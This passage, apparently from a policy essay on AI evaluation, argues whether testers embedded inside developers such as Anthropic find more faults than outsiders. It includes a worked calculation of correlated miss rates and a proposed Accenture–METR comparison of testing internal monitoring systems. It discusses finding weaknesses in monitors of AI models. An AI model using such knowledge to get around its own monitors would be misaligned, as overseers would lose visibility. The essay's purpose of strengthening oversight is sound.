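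### Whether working inside reveals more or spreads assumptions

Outside testers can't detect some faults. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model, shortly before its release, could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models, and a tester who can only send messages to a model can't learn how that monitoring works. An embedded tester who thinks exactly like the developer still has a much better chance of finding a weakness in an internal monitor than an outsider who can't see the monitor.

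Kalkar and colleagues object that evaluation on a developer's terms narrows the purpose of testing to what the developer needs to know. They see the growing talk of "embedded" evaluators as an early sign of capture by the industry. James Kwak's account of cultural capture would predict capture too, since embedded testers work beside the developer's staff every day. Charnock and colleagues point out that embedded inspectors are common in banking and nuclear power. That is good evidence that companies can host inspectors safely, but not that the inspectors keep their own judgement.

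For faults that are visible from both inside and outside, the answer depends on how much the tester's errors come to resemble the developer's. Suppose an outside tester misses 40 per cent of all faults, independently of the developer, so that eight faults escape both. Working inside halves the tester's miss rate to 20 per cent but makes its errors correlate with the developer's. By the earlier formula, the share that both miss is

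0.04 + 0.16r

The share of faults that escape both the developer and the tester is below 8 per cent only if r is less than 0.25. If the tester comes to use the developer's method, r is about 0.56 and 13 faults escape both. The tester was therefore more useful outside, even though it now finds more faults in total.

A tester can try to get the benefits of both working inside the developer and staying outside. Before the embedded work begins, it could write down its questions and the dangers it expects. At the end, it could check whether it dropped any of them because of evidence or because everyone inside found them uninteresting. Some of its staff could also stay outside and read the embedded team's draft with the developer's explanations removed. Both practices take time, and a team of six might not be able to spare anyone.

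Anthropic's arrangements could soon provide evidence on this. Kalkar and colleagues describe its partnership with Accenture as a full-service evaluation practice, and report that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of embedded evaluations. Accenture's staff probably have fewer friends and mentors in AI safety than METR's do, which could help them notice different faults. They may also have less experience with frontier models, so they might learn to test these models mostly from Anthropic. If they later tested other developers' models, they would bring Anthropic's habits with them.

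METR is also due to work inside Anthropic with nearly an employee's access. If Accenture and METR each examined the same monitoring system for the same number of weeks, and listed the faults they found before sharing results, Anthropic could count the faults that only one of them had found. If Accenture found many faults that METR missed, that would suggest that people from other fields are worth training. If METR found nearly everything on Accenture's list and much more, experience would look more valuable than a different background, at least for testing monitors.
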